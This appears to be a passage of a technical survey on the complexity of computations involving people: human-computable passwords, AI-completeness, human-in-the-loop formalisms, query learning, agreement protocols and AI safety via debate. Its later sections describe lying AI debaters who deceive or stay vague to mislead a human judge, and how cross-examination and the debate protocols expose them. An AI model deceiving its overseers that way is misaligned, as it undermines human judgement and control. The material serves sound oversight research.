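The password is 5569, and computing it takes 17 steps. The person never has to hold more than three chunks in memory: their place in the name, the last password digit and the current letter's digit. A twelve-letter name takes at most 58 steps, which just fits into a minute if each step takes a second.

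Without the shuffle, an attacker who knew the recipe could subtract each digit of a password from the next to find the secret digit of every letter in the name. With the shuffle, there are about 3.6 × 10^32 possible keys, and Blum and Vempala allow a computer attacker only 10^24 steps, which is more than the fastest supercomputer of the time could do in a week. But the attacker only has to try the 3.6 million ways to shuffle ten digits. For each one, the attacker can work backwards from a few stolen passwords and check whether a repeated letter always gets the same digit.

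The security of such a scheme therefore depends on how many passwords the attacker has seen. Blum and Vempala measure security with a number Q. An attacker who has seen fewer than Q passwords, for sites drawn at random, has less than a one in ten chance of guessing the next. Someone who uses nine or fewer passwords for everything has a Q of at most 3. *Towards Human Computable Passwords* (2014) also goes beyond growth rates by inviting cryptographers to break its schemes at stated sizes.

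Exact counting makes theorems harder to prove. Complexity theorists constantly rely on the fact that if one polynomial-time procedure feeds its output to another, the combination also runs in polynomial time. Blum and Vempala point out that this fails for mental computation. A person may be able to compute f and g separately but not one after the other, because the intermediate result doesn't fit in short-term memory. They also count only small mechanical steps. They mention that a scheme could ask someone to count the dogs in a photograph, but they leave such tasks out, and the model gives no step count for deciding whether a hotel bill is extravagant.

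### Can a machine learn human behaviour from examples?

A 2024 dispute shows how much can depend on the mathematical model of a person. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are at best decoys.

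Their proof concerns a problem called AI-by-Learning. A learner receives samples from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. The learner has to find a program A, no longer than a given length, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those that suit situation s, and n is the size of the situation. If one behaviour in ten is suitable, picking at random succeeds 10% of the time, and A has to beat that by only a small margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations get larger, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The learner has to succeed with only a similarly small probability. Because these requirements are so weak, a proof that the task is intractable looks very strong.

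The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a way of drawing samples, each with a question and a one-bit answer. The task is to tell whether some short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip, given a promise that one of the two is true. In 2022, the complexity theorist Shuichi Hirahara published a proof that this problem is hard.

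1. Suppose that a fast method could solve AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with questions as situations and answers as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
4. If the program beats chance, a short program predicts every answer. If it doesn't, no short program does.
5. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if that problem is intractable, no such method exists.

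Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to step 2. A method that learns from human behaviour need only work on samples of human behaviour, whereas the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a fast program can generate, including the output of cryptographic functions designed to look random. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, a chess player's moves obey the rules of chess. A method that exploits such structure may learn from human behaviour even if it fails on the Perfect-vs-Chance samples.

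Guerzhoy then replaces "human-like behaviour" in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that a computer cannot learn to label those photographs, although computers have done so since 2012. It would even show that a computer cannot learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. He compares the mistake to calling a particular satisfiability puzzle intractable because satisfiability in general is NP-complete. If every clause in the puzzle has only two options, a polynomial-time method solves it.

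This objection succeeds against the claim about human-like AI. The reduction does show that, assuming Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no fast method learns from every distribution a fast program can generate. But simple functions that nobody can learn efficiently from examples were already well known. The theorem is worded more cautiously in a Neerlandistiek (2024) report of a talk by van Rooij, according to which learning a model of human cognition from data is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The dispute is over what such assumptions would have to include. To apply the theorem to people, someone would have to show that human behaviour contains distributions as hard as those in the proof.

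Some human behaviour is hard to predict from examples. Anyone who enciphers messages by hand with a secret random key produces text that no learner can predict, and Blum and Vempala's passwords are designed to be hard to predict from a few examples. Guerzhoy considers repairing the argument with cases like these but doubts that the result would be interesting, because predicting behaviour without ever seeing the key is an artificial task. An AI system could be thoroughly human-like without being able to guess people's passwords. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that learning human behaviour is tractable. A proof in either direction would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, and would have to allow for learning methods that happen to suit that behaviour.

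### Giving polynomial time a meaning

A person doesn't grow with the input, so a theorem about a polynomial-time person needs some other quantity that does. The most literal choice is the person's working hours. At one step a second, a working life of 80,000 hours allows 288 million steps. A clerk who compares every line with every other could check a report of about 24,000 lines, and a clerk who tries every selection of receipts could handle 28 receipts. If we double the career, the first clerk reaches 34,000 lines and the second reaches 29 receipts. The difference between polynomial and exponential time therefore matters even when the hours are finite. A longer career doesn't enlarge the person's short-term memory, though, and it gives them more time to lose track of the work.

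If many people share the work, no one has to work for long. When Turing's clerk stops work and leaves a note, a different clerk can pick it up. Ten thousand people could make the 50 million comparisons for a 10,000-line report in under an hour and a half. HCH also uses many people who each work briefly. The work must split into pieces that one person can do from a short note, and the theorem's assumptions about the person must hold for everyone who takes part. Adding people doesn't make exponential methods practical. If all eight billion people on Earth each tried one selection a second, trying every selection from 100 receipts would take about five trillion years.

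The limit can also apply to a set of instructions instead of a person's life. A page that explains how to compare every line with every other works for a report of any length and takes roughly n² steps to carry out. A person has to understand the page and be able to carry out any single step, but nobody has to finish the longest reports. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the Turing machine in much this way. Limiting the instructions also rules out storing all the answers in a table, because one page cannot hold the answers for inputs of every length.

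On this reading, though, a problem's membership in P means only that suitable instructions exist. A program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs in constant time, but for 350 years nobody could have written it. A theorem that relies on the person's ability to solve a problem in P therefore applies only if someone has found the instructions and given them to the person. Nobody has written instructions for recognising extravagant hotel bills, so a program that depends on that judgement has to get it from the clerk.

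## What does an algorithm gain by asking a person questions?

A program that asks a person questions can get information that exists nowhere else, such as the clerk's sense of which hotel bills are extravagant. It can also get answers that it could in principle work out alone, but only with far too much computation. For some problems, researchers have proved how many questions the program must ask to get either benefit.

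### The human-assisted Turing machine

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, proposed a complexity theory that includes a person in the computation. Their human-assisted Turing machine is an oracle machine whose oracle is a person. The person can decide certain languages (decision problems), and each answer takes one step. An algorithm's complexity is a pair ⟨Φ_H, Φ_M⟩, where Φ_H measures the person's work and Φ_M the machine's.

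One example is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. A program can pass by forwarding each message to a person and returning the reply. If the person remembers the conversation, the program forwards only the newest message each time, and the complexity of handling n messages is ⟨O(n), O(n)⟩, where O(n) means at most some constant times n.

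But a standard oracle has no memory between queries, so the program must send the whole conversation each time. For 40 messages, it copies 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 messages instead of 40, and the machine's part rises to O(n²). The person's part is still 40 steps, even though the person now reads 820 messages. If we also count reading, the complexity becomes ⟨O(n²), O(n²)⟩.

Shahaf and Amir allowed for this by modelling a person who takes longer to answer longer questions. Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012) lists this model and two others: a person who is right only with some probability, and a person whose performance depends on a reward.

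Some algorithms can't be ranked if we count questions and copied lines separately. The halving search for a wrong running total, for example, took 14 questions and up to 140,000 copied lines, whereas asking about every line would take 10,000 questions and 10,000 copied lines. Halving is better only if one answer from the clerk takes more effort than copying about 13 lines, and the theory doesn't specify how the two compare.

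### AI-complete problems

Researchers had long used "AI-complete" informally for problems that seem to need the whole of human intelligence, such as understanding language. Yampolskiy turned this into a definition modelled on NP-completeness. He starts from a Human Oracle, a function that takes a string and returns a person's answer. A problem is AI-complete if

1. the Human Oracle can solve it, and
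2. a polynomial-time algorithm can convert every other problem that the Human Oracle can solve into it.

A problem is AI-hard if an AI-complete problem reduces to it, whether or not people can solve it. Yampolskiy argues that the Turing test is AI-complete, because the judge can pose any problem as a question to the hidden partner and compare the reply with the Human Oracle's answer. He then reduces the Turing test to answering questions, and answering questions to understanding speech, since a program can read a written question aloud.

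Whether the argument works depends on whose answers the oracle gives. Yampolskiy offers two versions. HumanBest can do whatever any human mind can do, and HumanAverage returns the average decision of all human minds. HumanBest can translate a sentence from Basque, but HumanAverage probably can't, because most people can't read Basque. Neither version settles whether a hotel bill is extravagant. The best minds may disagree, and an average of everyone's opinions may not match the policy of any actual office.

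The proof about the Turing test needs HumanBest, because it covers every problem that anyone can solve. But an ordinary Turing test requires only replies that a person could give. If the judge asks for a proof of a difficult theorem, a person could reply "I have no idea." A machine can therefore pass without being able to solve the problems that are supposed to reduce to the test.

Yampolskiy excludes chess because a starting position on a standard board can hold only a limited amount of information. A five-minute conversation is also limited, since it has only finitely many possible transcripts. The reduction works only if the test allows questions of any length and the person can answer them.

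The definition would also stop separating hard problems from easy ones if a program could solve every Human Oracle problem in polynomial time. The conversion in condition 2 would then be trivial for yes-or-no problems. To convert a question about Basque grammar into a question about whether a picture is dark, the program would answer the grammar question itself, then output a black picture for yes and a white one for no. Recognising dark pictures would therefore be AI-complete, and so would every other yes-or-no problem that people can solve, unless its answer never varies. Similarly, nearly every problem in P would be NP-complete if P = NP.

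Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises an argument that some current AI systems already perform beyond "Turing-test level". Yampolskiy classed programming as AI-hard but not AI-complete because nobody was known to be able to write a program that passes the Turing test. If people have now written one, he needs a different example of a problem that is AI-hard but not AI-complete. Even performance beyond Turing-test level would not prove that these systems solve every Human Oracle problem.

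Logicians had discussed the term on a mailing list in 2007. John McCarthy (2007), who coined "artificial intelligence", wrote in *AI-completeness* that nobody had proved any problem AI-complete, but he suggested as a candidate the problem of deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. No algorithm can decide this. Shipman (2007), in a reply with the same title, pointed out that the problem therefore seems AI-hard, but is AI-complete only if the Church-Turing thesis fails for people.

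Chow (2007), in the message that began the exchange, preferred to call a problem AI-complete if the methods that produce a solver for it also produce solvers for every other problem that needs intelligence. A translation program need not play chess, as long as the method that produced it could also produce a chess program. This definition avoids the trouble with easy conversions, but the term "method" is too vague to use in a theorem.

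### Monitoring, a final answer and repeated consultation

The phrase "human in the loop" covers very different ways of involving a person in a decision made by software. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use oracle machines to distinguish them. They call a query real if the possible outputs differ depending on the person's answer. The person may also press an emergency stop, which ends the computation with no output, but that option alone does not make a query real.

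- In trivial monitoring, the program asks no real queries. It works out its own verdict on an expense report, and the clerk can only let the verdict stand or stop the program.
- In an endpoint action, the program asks one real query and returns the answer unchanged. It might pick out the one doubtful hotel bill and let the clerk's decision settle the whole report. In computability theory this is a many-one reduction.
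- In an involved interaction, the program asks several real queries, perhaps with no limit fixed in advance, and continues to compute between them. It might count the extravagant bills and refuse the report after the sixth. This is a Turing reduction.

Repeated consultation is more powerful because the program can work with the answers. Even reversing a single answer can matter. Suppose an oracle says whether a given machine ever halts. A program can decide whether a machine runs for ever by asking the oracle and reversing its answer. A program that has to return the answer unchanged can't do this, because it would have to convert every machine M into a machine M′ that halts exactly when M does not. Running M and M′ side by side to see which one halts would then solve the halting problem without an oracle, which is impossible.

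This comparison assumes that the form of the question is fixed. If the person can answer richer questions, one final choice can replace a fixed series of smaller ones. Chiodo and colleagues describe a route planner that asks a driver 20 yes-or-no questions about speed, fuel stops and so on. In theory, it could list a route for every combination of answers and ask the driver to pick one. But the list would have 2^20 entries, more than a million, which is too many for a driver to read.

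Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, partly because each real query gives the person some idea of what the machine is doing. This does not follow from the definition. A query that only determines whether a report is printed in blue or black is real, since the outputs differ, but it gives the clerk no useful control. Chiodo and colleagues recognise the danger of pointless questions and the difficulty of proving that a simpler arrangement would not have worked. They also find that the more often a person and a machine exchange work, the harder it is to say who is responsible for the result.

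### Learning a rule from a teacher

*Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), by the computer scientist Dana Angluin, shows precisely how much a learner can achieve by asking repeated questions about a finite automaton. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, has a fixed number of states and no tape, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. The learner tries to identify an automaton that a teacher knows, and may ask two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the automaton accepts a particular string. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or gives a counterexample, a string that the proposed automaton wrongly accepts or rejects.

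Suppose the clerk has a rule for cash advances. Each account is a string of As (advances) and Rs (repayments). The clerk passes an account if the employee never has two advances at once, never repays an advance that does not exist, and owes nothing at the end. A streamlined version of Angluin's algorithm learns the rule as follows.

1. The learner asks about the empty account, A, R, AA and AR. The clerk passes the empty account and AR, and refuses the others.
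2. Two states, "pass" and "refuse", are enough to explain these answers. The learner conjectures an automaton in which A and R both lead to "refuse", and a further R leads back to "pass".
3. This automaton would accept RR, a repayment of nothing followed by another. The clerk gives RR as a counterexample.
4. The learner now knows that A and R lead to different states, because adding an R rescues the first account but not the second. It adds a third state and asks about AAR, ARR, RA, RAR and RRR to find out where each symbol leads.
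5. The new conjecture has the states "settled", "advance open" and "beyond repair". The clerk confirms it.

This took ten membership queries and two conjectures. In general, if the smallest correct automaton has n states, Angluin's algorithm needs at most n conjectures. If the alphabet has k symbols and no counterexample is longer than m symbols, it also needs at most (k + 1)(n + m(n − 1))n membership queries. Its running time is polynomial in n, m and k. For 22 states, two symbols and counterexamples of at most 20 symbols, the algorithm needs at most 22 conjectures and fewer than 30,000 membership queries.

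Without counterexamples, no method can do nearly as well. Suppose the clerk passes exactly one string of 20 symbols, like the code of a combination lock. A 22-state automaton can express this rule, and there are 2^20 possible codes. Each "no" rules out only one code, so the learner may need 1,048,575 membership queries. With an equivalence query, it can conjecture that nothing passes, and the clerk has to reply with the code.

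Membership queries are just as necessary. In 1990 Angluin proved that no polynomial-time learner can learn automata from equivalence queries alone if each conjecture has to be an automaton. For a certain family of automata, the teacher can always choose a counterexample that eliminates only a tiny share of the remaining candidates, so the learner needs more than polynomially many conjectures. A learner that could conjecture any set of strings would need far fewer, because it could propose the majority vote of the remaining candidates, and each counterexample would then eliminate at least half of them. However, working out the votes might take exponential time.

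Judging one account is routine work for the clerk, but the theorem also requires the clerk to check conjectures, which means comparing a diagram with their own practice on infinitely many possible accounts. Angluin showed that the learner can test its conjectures on random accounts instead. To be 99% confident of a rule that is wrong on at most 1% of accounts, the learner needs about 530 random accounts to test the first conjecture, and each later test needs about 70 more than the one before. The clerk then answers only membership queries, but the learner is no longer guaranteed to find the exact rule.

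### Sorting with "same cluster?" queries

Angluin's teacher supplies information the learner lacks. A person can also save a program computation, even when the program already has all the data. Ashtiani, Kushagra and Ben-David (2016), in *Clustering with Same-Cluster Queries*, prove this for k-means clustering, where the task is to divide n points into k clusters so that the sum of the squared distances from each point to its cluster's centre is as small as possible. The points might be receipts, placed by amount, date and distance from the office. Finding the best division is NP-hard, even for two clusters.

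The program may ask the person whether two points belong to the same cluster. The theorem also needs the clusters to be reasonably well separated. For some number γ greater than 1, every point x inside a cluster with centre μ and every point y outside it must satisfy

γ · d(x, μ) < d(y, μ),

where d is distance. If γ is 1.5 and the farthest member of a cluster is 10 units from its centre, every outsider must be more than 15 units away.

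The program first asks about randomly drawn receipts until it has enough from one cluster to estimate that cluster's centre by averaging them. It then sorts all the receipts by their distance from that estimate. Because of the margin, the cluster's members come before all the others, so the program can find the boundary by repeatedly halving the list. For 10,000 receipts, this takes about 14 queries. The program then removes the cluster and repeats the process until no clusters are left.

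If δ is the chance of failure that we accept, the number of queries is of the order of

k log n + k² (log k + log(1/δ)) / (γ − 1)⁴.

To stay within this count, the program must keep its answers from one round to the next, because drawing a new sample each round would turn the k² into k³. For 10,000 receipts, ten clusters, γ = 1.5 and δ = 1%, the first term is about 130 and the second about 16,000. These figures use base-2 logarithms and leave out a constant factor that Ashtiani and colleagues do not state.

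A program could also ignore distances and compare each receipt with one from every known cluster. The number of queries is already polynomial with this method, and here it is at most 90,000. But it grows much more slowly with the method that uses distances. For ten million receipts, direct comparison may take 90 million queries, while the distance method needs only about 100 more than for 10,000 receipts. But at a margin of γ = 1.1, the second term is about 10 million, so direct comparison is the better choice for 10,000 receipts.

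Without any queries, the problem is NP-hard even for γ = √3.4, about 1.84, when the number of clusters grows as a fixed power of n. Ashtiani and colleagues also show that it stays NP-hard with a very small number of queries. Suppose a fast program needed only 14 yes-or-no answers. Another program could try all 2^14 = 16,384 possible sets of answers without asking anybody, and keep the clustering with the lowest cost. Any constant multiple of log k + log n queries likewise leaves only polynomially many sets to try, so the problem is still NP-hard with that many. The number of queries needed lies somewhere between this lower bound and the upper bound.

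The trick works because the program can calculate how good each clustering is and recognise the best. It fails for extravagant hotel bills because the program cannot calculate which of the 16,384 sets of answers the clerk would give. So even one answer can be valuable when it supplies information the program cannot calculate, but a program needs more than logarithmically many answers to save more than a polynomial amount of computation on a problem like clustering.

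The comparison with NP-hardness holds only if the person's answers are all correct and match the best k-means clustering, so the person must answer each question about a pair according to the solution of an NP-hard problem. If several clusterings are equally good, the answers must all follow the same one, as *Approximate Clustering with Same-Cluster Queries* (2017) notes. A clerk who sorts receipts by some other standard may still help, because the program recovers whatever clustering the clerk has in mind, provided that the clustering has the margin and each centre is the average of its cluster. The clerk then supplies information about their own standard rather than the solution to the k-means problem.

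### How long must two parties talk before they agree?

In all these results, the program asks questions and the person is the authority on the answers. If both have evidence, they may instead exchange opinions until they agree. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people cannot "agree to disagree" if they start from the same prior (the same probabilities before either sees any evidence) and update it correctly. If their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on, the estimates are equal.

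Suppose a report is fraudulent exactly when a receipt is altered and the bank has no record of the payment. These two conditions are independent, and each has a probability of one half. The clerk sees that the receipt is altered and announces a 50% chance of fraud. The program has the bank records, which contain no record of the payment. The clerk would have said 0% if the receipt were genuine, so the program can infer that it is altered. The program then outputs 100%, and the clerk now agrees.

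In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson asked how long such a conversation takes when the evidence is more complicated. He proved that two parties need to exchange at most about 1/ε² bits to bring their estimates within ε of each other with high probability, however much evidence they hold. For estimates within five percentage points, that is about 400 bits, up to a constant factor. If the parties take turns announcing their estimates and accept a probability δ of failure, *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) gives Aaronson's bound as a constant times 1/(ε²δ) messages, where 1/(ε²δ) is 4,000 for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1.

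The reason is that the parties can't keep surprising each other. The average square of a party's estimate, taken over all the situations that the prior allows, never falls as the party learns more, and it can't exceed 1. As long as the estimates still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each exchange raises this average by about δε², so there can be only about 1/(ε²δ) such exchanges. Aaronson also gives an example in which taking turns to announce estimates uses nearly as many bits as his upper bound allows, but he shows that a different protocol does better.

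The theorem assumes that both parties are honest, share a prior and update by the rules of probability. Even then, agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that Aaronson's result leaves open when the agreed estimate is approximately correct. Suppose the report is instead fraudulent when exactly one of the two warning signs is present. The clerk and the program each announce 50%, whatever they have seen, and agree at once, even though together they have enough evidence to be certain.

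Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, extends the analysis to N parties, some of them people and some AI systems, who must agree on M objectives. His parties may start from different priors. They are still rational, and in his main result they have unlimited computing power. For one objective whose task has D possible situations, they can agree after a number of messages of the order of

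N²D + N⁷ / (δε)².

The first term arises because the parties start without a common prior. Aaronson's bound has no such term, because his parties share a prior from the start. Here, each party begins with groups of situations that it can't tell apart, and informative messages split these groups. After at most about N × D splits the parties have a common prior, and each split may take about N messages. They can then follow Aaronson's method, which accounts for the second term. With two parties, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the second term is about 5 million. If a situation consists of 40 yes-or-no facts, D is about a trillion and the first term exceeds 4 trillion.

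Nayebi also proves that, for some objectives and priors, N parties with M objectives must exchange at least on the order of M × N² × log(1/ε) bits, whatever protocol they use. This is very little for two parties and one objective, but roughly 40 million bits for 100 parties and 1,000 objectives with ε = 0.05. More computing power cannot reduce that number, but the parties may need far fewer bits if the objectives overlap or they already have similar views. When the parties have limited computing power and their messages are noisy, Nayebi's method still reaches agreement, but in the worst case it takes exponentially longer.

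*Tractable Agreement Protocols* drops the strong assumption that a person updates perfectly on every message and requires calibration instead. A party is calibrated if, for example, events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The protocols require a version of calibration that also accounts for what the other party has just said. They run in polynomial time and need no shared prior, yet they reach agreement about as fast as Aaronson's. Because calibration is a property of a long series of predictions, the protocols guarantee agreement in most conversations in the series, but any single one may still end in disagreement.

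## What can a polynomial-time person decide by judging a debate?

In a debate, two parties compete to persuade a judge, and either may lie, unlike the parties in the agreement theorems, who tell each other the truth. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way for tasks whose results a person can't check unaided. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner.

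"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover beaches, weather and every other destination, but the debate follows a single line of argument. The judge relies on each debater to make the strongest reply available.

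Irving and colleagues model the person as a polynomial-time algorithm H to measure how much the judge gains from the debate. H reads the question and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 or 0.

### From one answer to many rounds

If H answers questions alone, it can decide only problems in P. If Alice may propose an answer for H to check, the class of problems H can decide becomes NP. For example, she can point out the receipts that add up to exactly €3,120.

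Bob's reply extends what H can decide. Suppose the question is whether the clerk can remove ten receipts from a report so that no selection of the others adds up to €3,120. Alice names ten receipts, Bob offers a selection from the rest, and H adds it up. Alice can win if a suitable ten exist. Otherwise, whichever ten she names, Bob can offer a selection that adds up to €3,120.

In the table, q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

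| Statements | With best play, Alice wins if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| a fixed number n | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, …, xₙ) = 1 | ΣₙP |
| polynomially many in the length of q | the same, with more statements for longer questions | PSPACE |

The classes for debates with a fixed number of statements form the polynomial hierarchy. Each class contains the one before, but if P = NP they all equal P. Nobody has ruled that out, so nobody has proved that Bob's reply ever helps.

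### The PSPACE theorem

A game with three on/off switches shows how the last row works. Alice sets switch 1, Bob sets switch 2, and Alice sets switch 3. She claims that she can meet three conditions whatever Bob does:

- Switch 1 or switch 2 is on.
- Switch 2 or switch 3 is on.
- Switch 2 or switch 3 is off.

In symbols, her claim is

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃),

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". This is a quantified Boolean formula, and Goldberg (2022), in *Computational Complexity; slides 9, HT 2022 PSPACE-complete problems, alternating TMs*, calls such a contest the Formula Game. It might go as follows.

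1. Alice turns switch 1 on. If she left it off, Bob could break the first condition by leaving switch 2 off.
2. Bob turns switch 2 on.
3. Alice leaves switch 3 off, because the last two conditions require switches 2 and 3 to differ.
4. The judge checks the three conditions against "on, on, off". All of them hold, so Alice wins.

If Bob had left switch 2 off, Alice would have turned switch 3 on. Her claim is therefore true.

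The same reasoning works for any number of switches. If the formula is true on Alice's turn, "there is" means that she has at least one move that keeps it true. If it is true on Bob's turn, "for every" means that all his moves keep it true. Alice can therefore keep it true until the end, when the judge finds every condition met. If the formula is false, Bob can keep it false in the same way. With 100 switches there are 2^100 possible settings, but the debate takes 100 moves and the judge checks only one setting.

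The last step of the proof is the textbook theorem that every problem in PSPACE reduces to a formula of this kind. Its proof repeatedly halves a computation. A machine with polynomial memory may run for exponentially many steps, but a description of its tape, head position and state at any one moment is only polynomially long. Suppose Alice claims that a machine reaches a certain result after 2^40 steps, or about a trillion. She writes down this description for the halfway point. If her result is wrong, at least one half of the computation contains an error, and Bob picks a half that does. They repeat this on the half he picks, and after 40 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks against the machine's rule table.

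Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six.

1. She says that four are in the range 1–8 and three in 9–16. Bob challenges the second count.
2. She says that one is in 9–12 and two in 13–16. Bob challenges the second count.
3. She says that one is in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob again challenges the second.
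4. She says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob challenges 15. The judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

If the range is all numbers of up to 60 binary digits, the debate takes about 60 rounds. The range contains more than 10^18 numbers, but the judge only checks some additions and tests one number.

A polynomial-time person can't decide any problem outside PSPACE by judging a debate of polynomial length, because a machine can try every possible exchange, reusing the same memory for each, just as it can try every candidate proof for a problem in NP.

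Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer had proved essentially the same theorem in *Alternation* (1981), for machines rather than debates. A nondeterministic machine accepts if at least one series of choices leads to acceptance. Their alternating machine also has a second kind of choice, where every option must lead to acceptance. In a debate, Alice makes the first kind of choice and Bob makes the second. *Alternation* shows that alternating machines decide exactly the problems in PSPACE when they run in polynomial time, and exactly those in EXP when they have polynomial memory and no time limit. The 2018 paper's contribution was to treat the final check as a person's judgement.

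### What the judge and the debaters must be able to do

The theorem lets us choose any polynomial-time procedure for the judge, who carries it out correctly. One error in the final primality test would reverse the verdict, however well Alice and Bob had argued. The procedure also differs between problems, so the judge needs new instructions for each one.

The debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. In the prime-counting debate, Bob must know which of Alice's two counts is false in every round. If he could only guess, he would expose a single false claim among 16 numbers with probability 1/16, and among 2^60 numbers he would have almost no chance. (A later section covers debaters with limited power.)

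The judge can't tell from the exchange whether the debaters played well. Suppose Alice has to set both her switches before Bob sets his. Her claim is now false, because Bob can always set switch 2 to match switch 3 and break one of the last two conditions. But if she chooses "on" and "off" and Bob carelessly turns switch 2 on, the judge again sees "on, on, off" and again declares her the winner. A judge who doesn't trust the debaters to play optimally can accept only what their statements prove. Alice could have written all those statements herself, so the judge is again just checking a proposed answer, which limits the judge to problems in NP.

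Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They take the theorem to show that, in principle, debate could be limited only by the debaters' abilities and training, not the judge's. They say it is an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in front of a human judge.

Irving and colleagues also point out that the halving method fails for random processes. If Alice is asked to simulate 1,000 coin flips and reports 1,000 heads, Bob can't name a wrong step, because any single flip could have come up heads. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the theorem hold again, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to debate such simulations.

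"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with a judge that makes mistakes, an image classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, and 74.4% when the liar did not have to name one and won if the judge gave any wrong answer.

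### Cross-examination

Liars can also avoid commitment by being vague. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people about physics puzzles. In one, a debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg displaces more water and the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the trapped air together, its displacement does not increase. If it means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but the tub need not overflow. The debater could switch meanings depending on which part of the argument was attacked.

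The halving debate has the same weakness when a machine uses exponential memory. Alice can't write down the machine's whole tape at the halfway point, because it is longer than the judge can read. She can describe only part of it, so she can invent the missing details later to suit whichever half Bob challenges.

Barnes and colleagues therefore let each debater cross-examine copies of the other. Bob can question copies of Alice from earlier points in the debate, which don't know what has happened since and can't talk to one another. If their answers contradict each other, Bob can show the judge the contradiction. Otherwise, Alice has in effect committed herself to every detail of her argument, and Bob can look for the mistake.

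In the tiling problem, for example, Alice may claim that the tiles can cover a floor 10^20 tiles wide. Nobody could read the whole plan, but a copy of Alice can say which tile belongs on any given square. If each copy answers about one square and the same question always gets the same answer, the possible answers make up a complete plan. If the tiles can't cover the floor, the plan must have an error, such as two neighbouring tiles whose edges don't match. Bob names the two squares, and the judge asks one copy about each and compares the edges. If Alice has a valid plan, Bob can't find such a pair. The judge reads only the coordinates of two squares and the tiles on them.

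The same method works for every problem in NEXP. Alice commits to an exponentially long proof and to every step of checking it, and Bob names one wrong step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives NEXP, instead of PSPACE, as the complexity class for debate with cross-examination. NEXP contains EXP, which is larger than P, so cross-examination lets the judge decide problems outside P even if P = PSPACE and ordinary debate adds nothing.

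When a computation is short enough to write out in full, Alice and Bob can use the protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Alice writes down all T steps, Bob gives the address of a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that address. The judge's work grows with log T instead of T, because a longer computation mainly means a longer address to read.

### How much must the judge read?

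*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by the number of bits read. Let f be a function that takes an input x of n bits and returns 0 or 1. Alice argues that f(x) = 0 and Bob argues that f(x) = 1. Both can see x, and they take turns writing messages of any length. The judge reads individual bits of x or of the messages, and may choose each one based on the bits already read. The debate query complexity of f, written DQC(f), is the smallest ℓ for which some debate lets the honest debater always win while the judge reads at most ℓ bits.

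The earlier 10,000-line expense report can be given as one input bit per line, recording whether that line is proper. Without debaters, a program had to check every line to find out whether all were proper. In a debate, Alice claims that some line is improper and writes its number in 14 bits. The judge reads the number and then the bit for that line, 15 bits in total. If every line is proper, the bit for whichever line Alice names will show that her claim is false.

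For other functions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. They prove that

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3

for any circuit that computes f. The debate has three steps.

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit.
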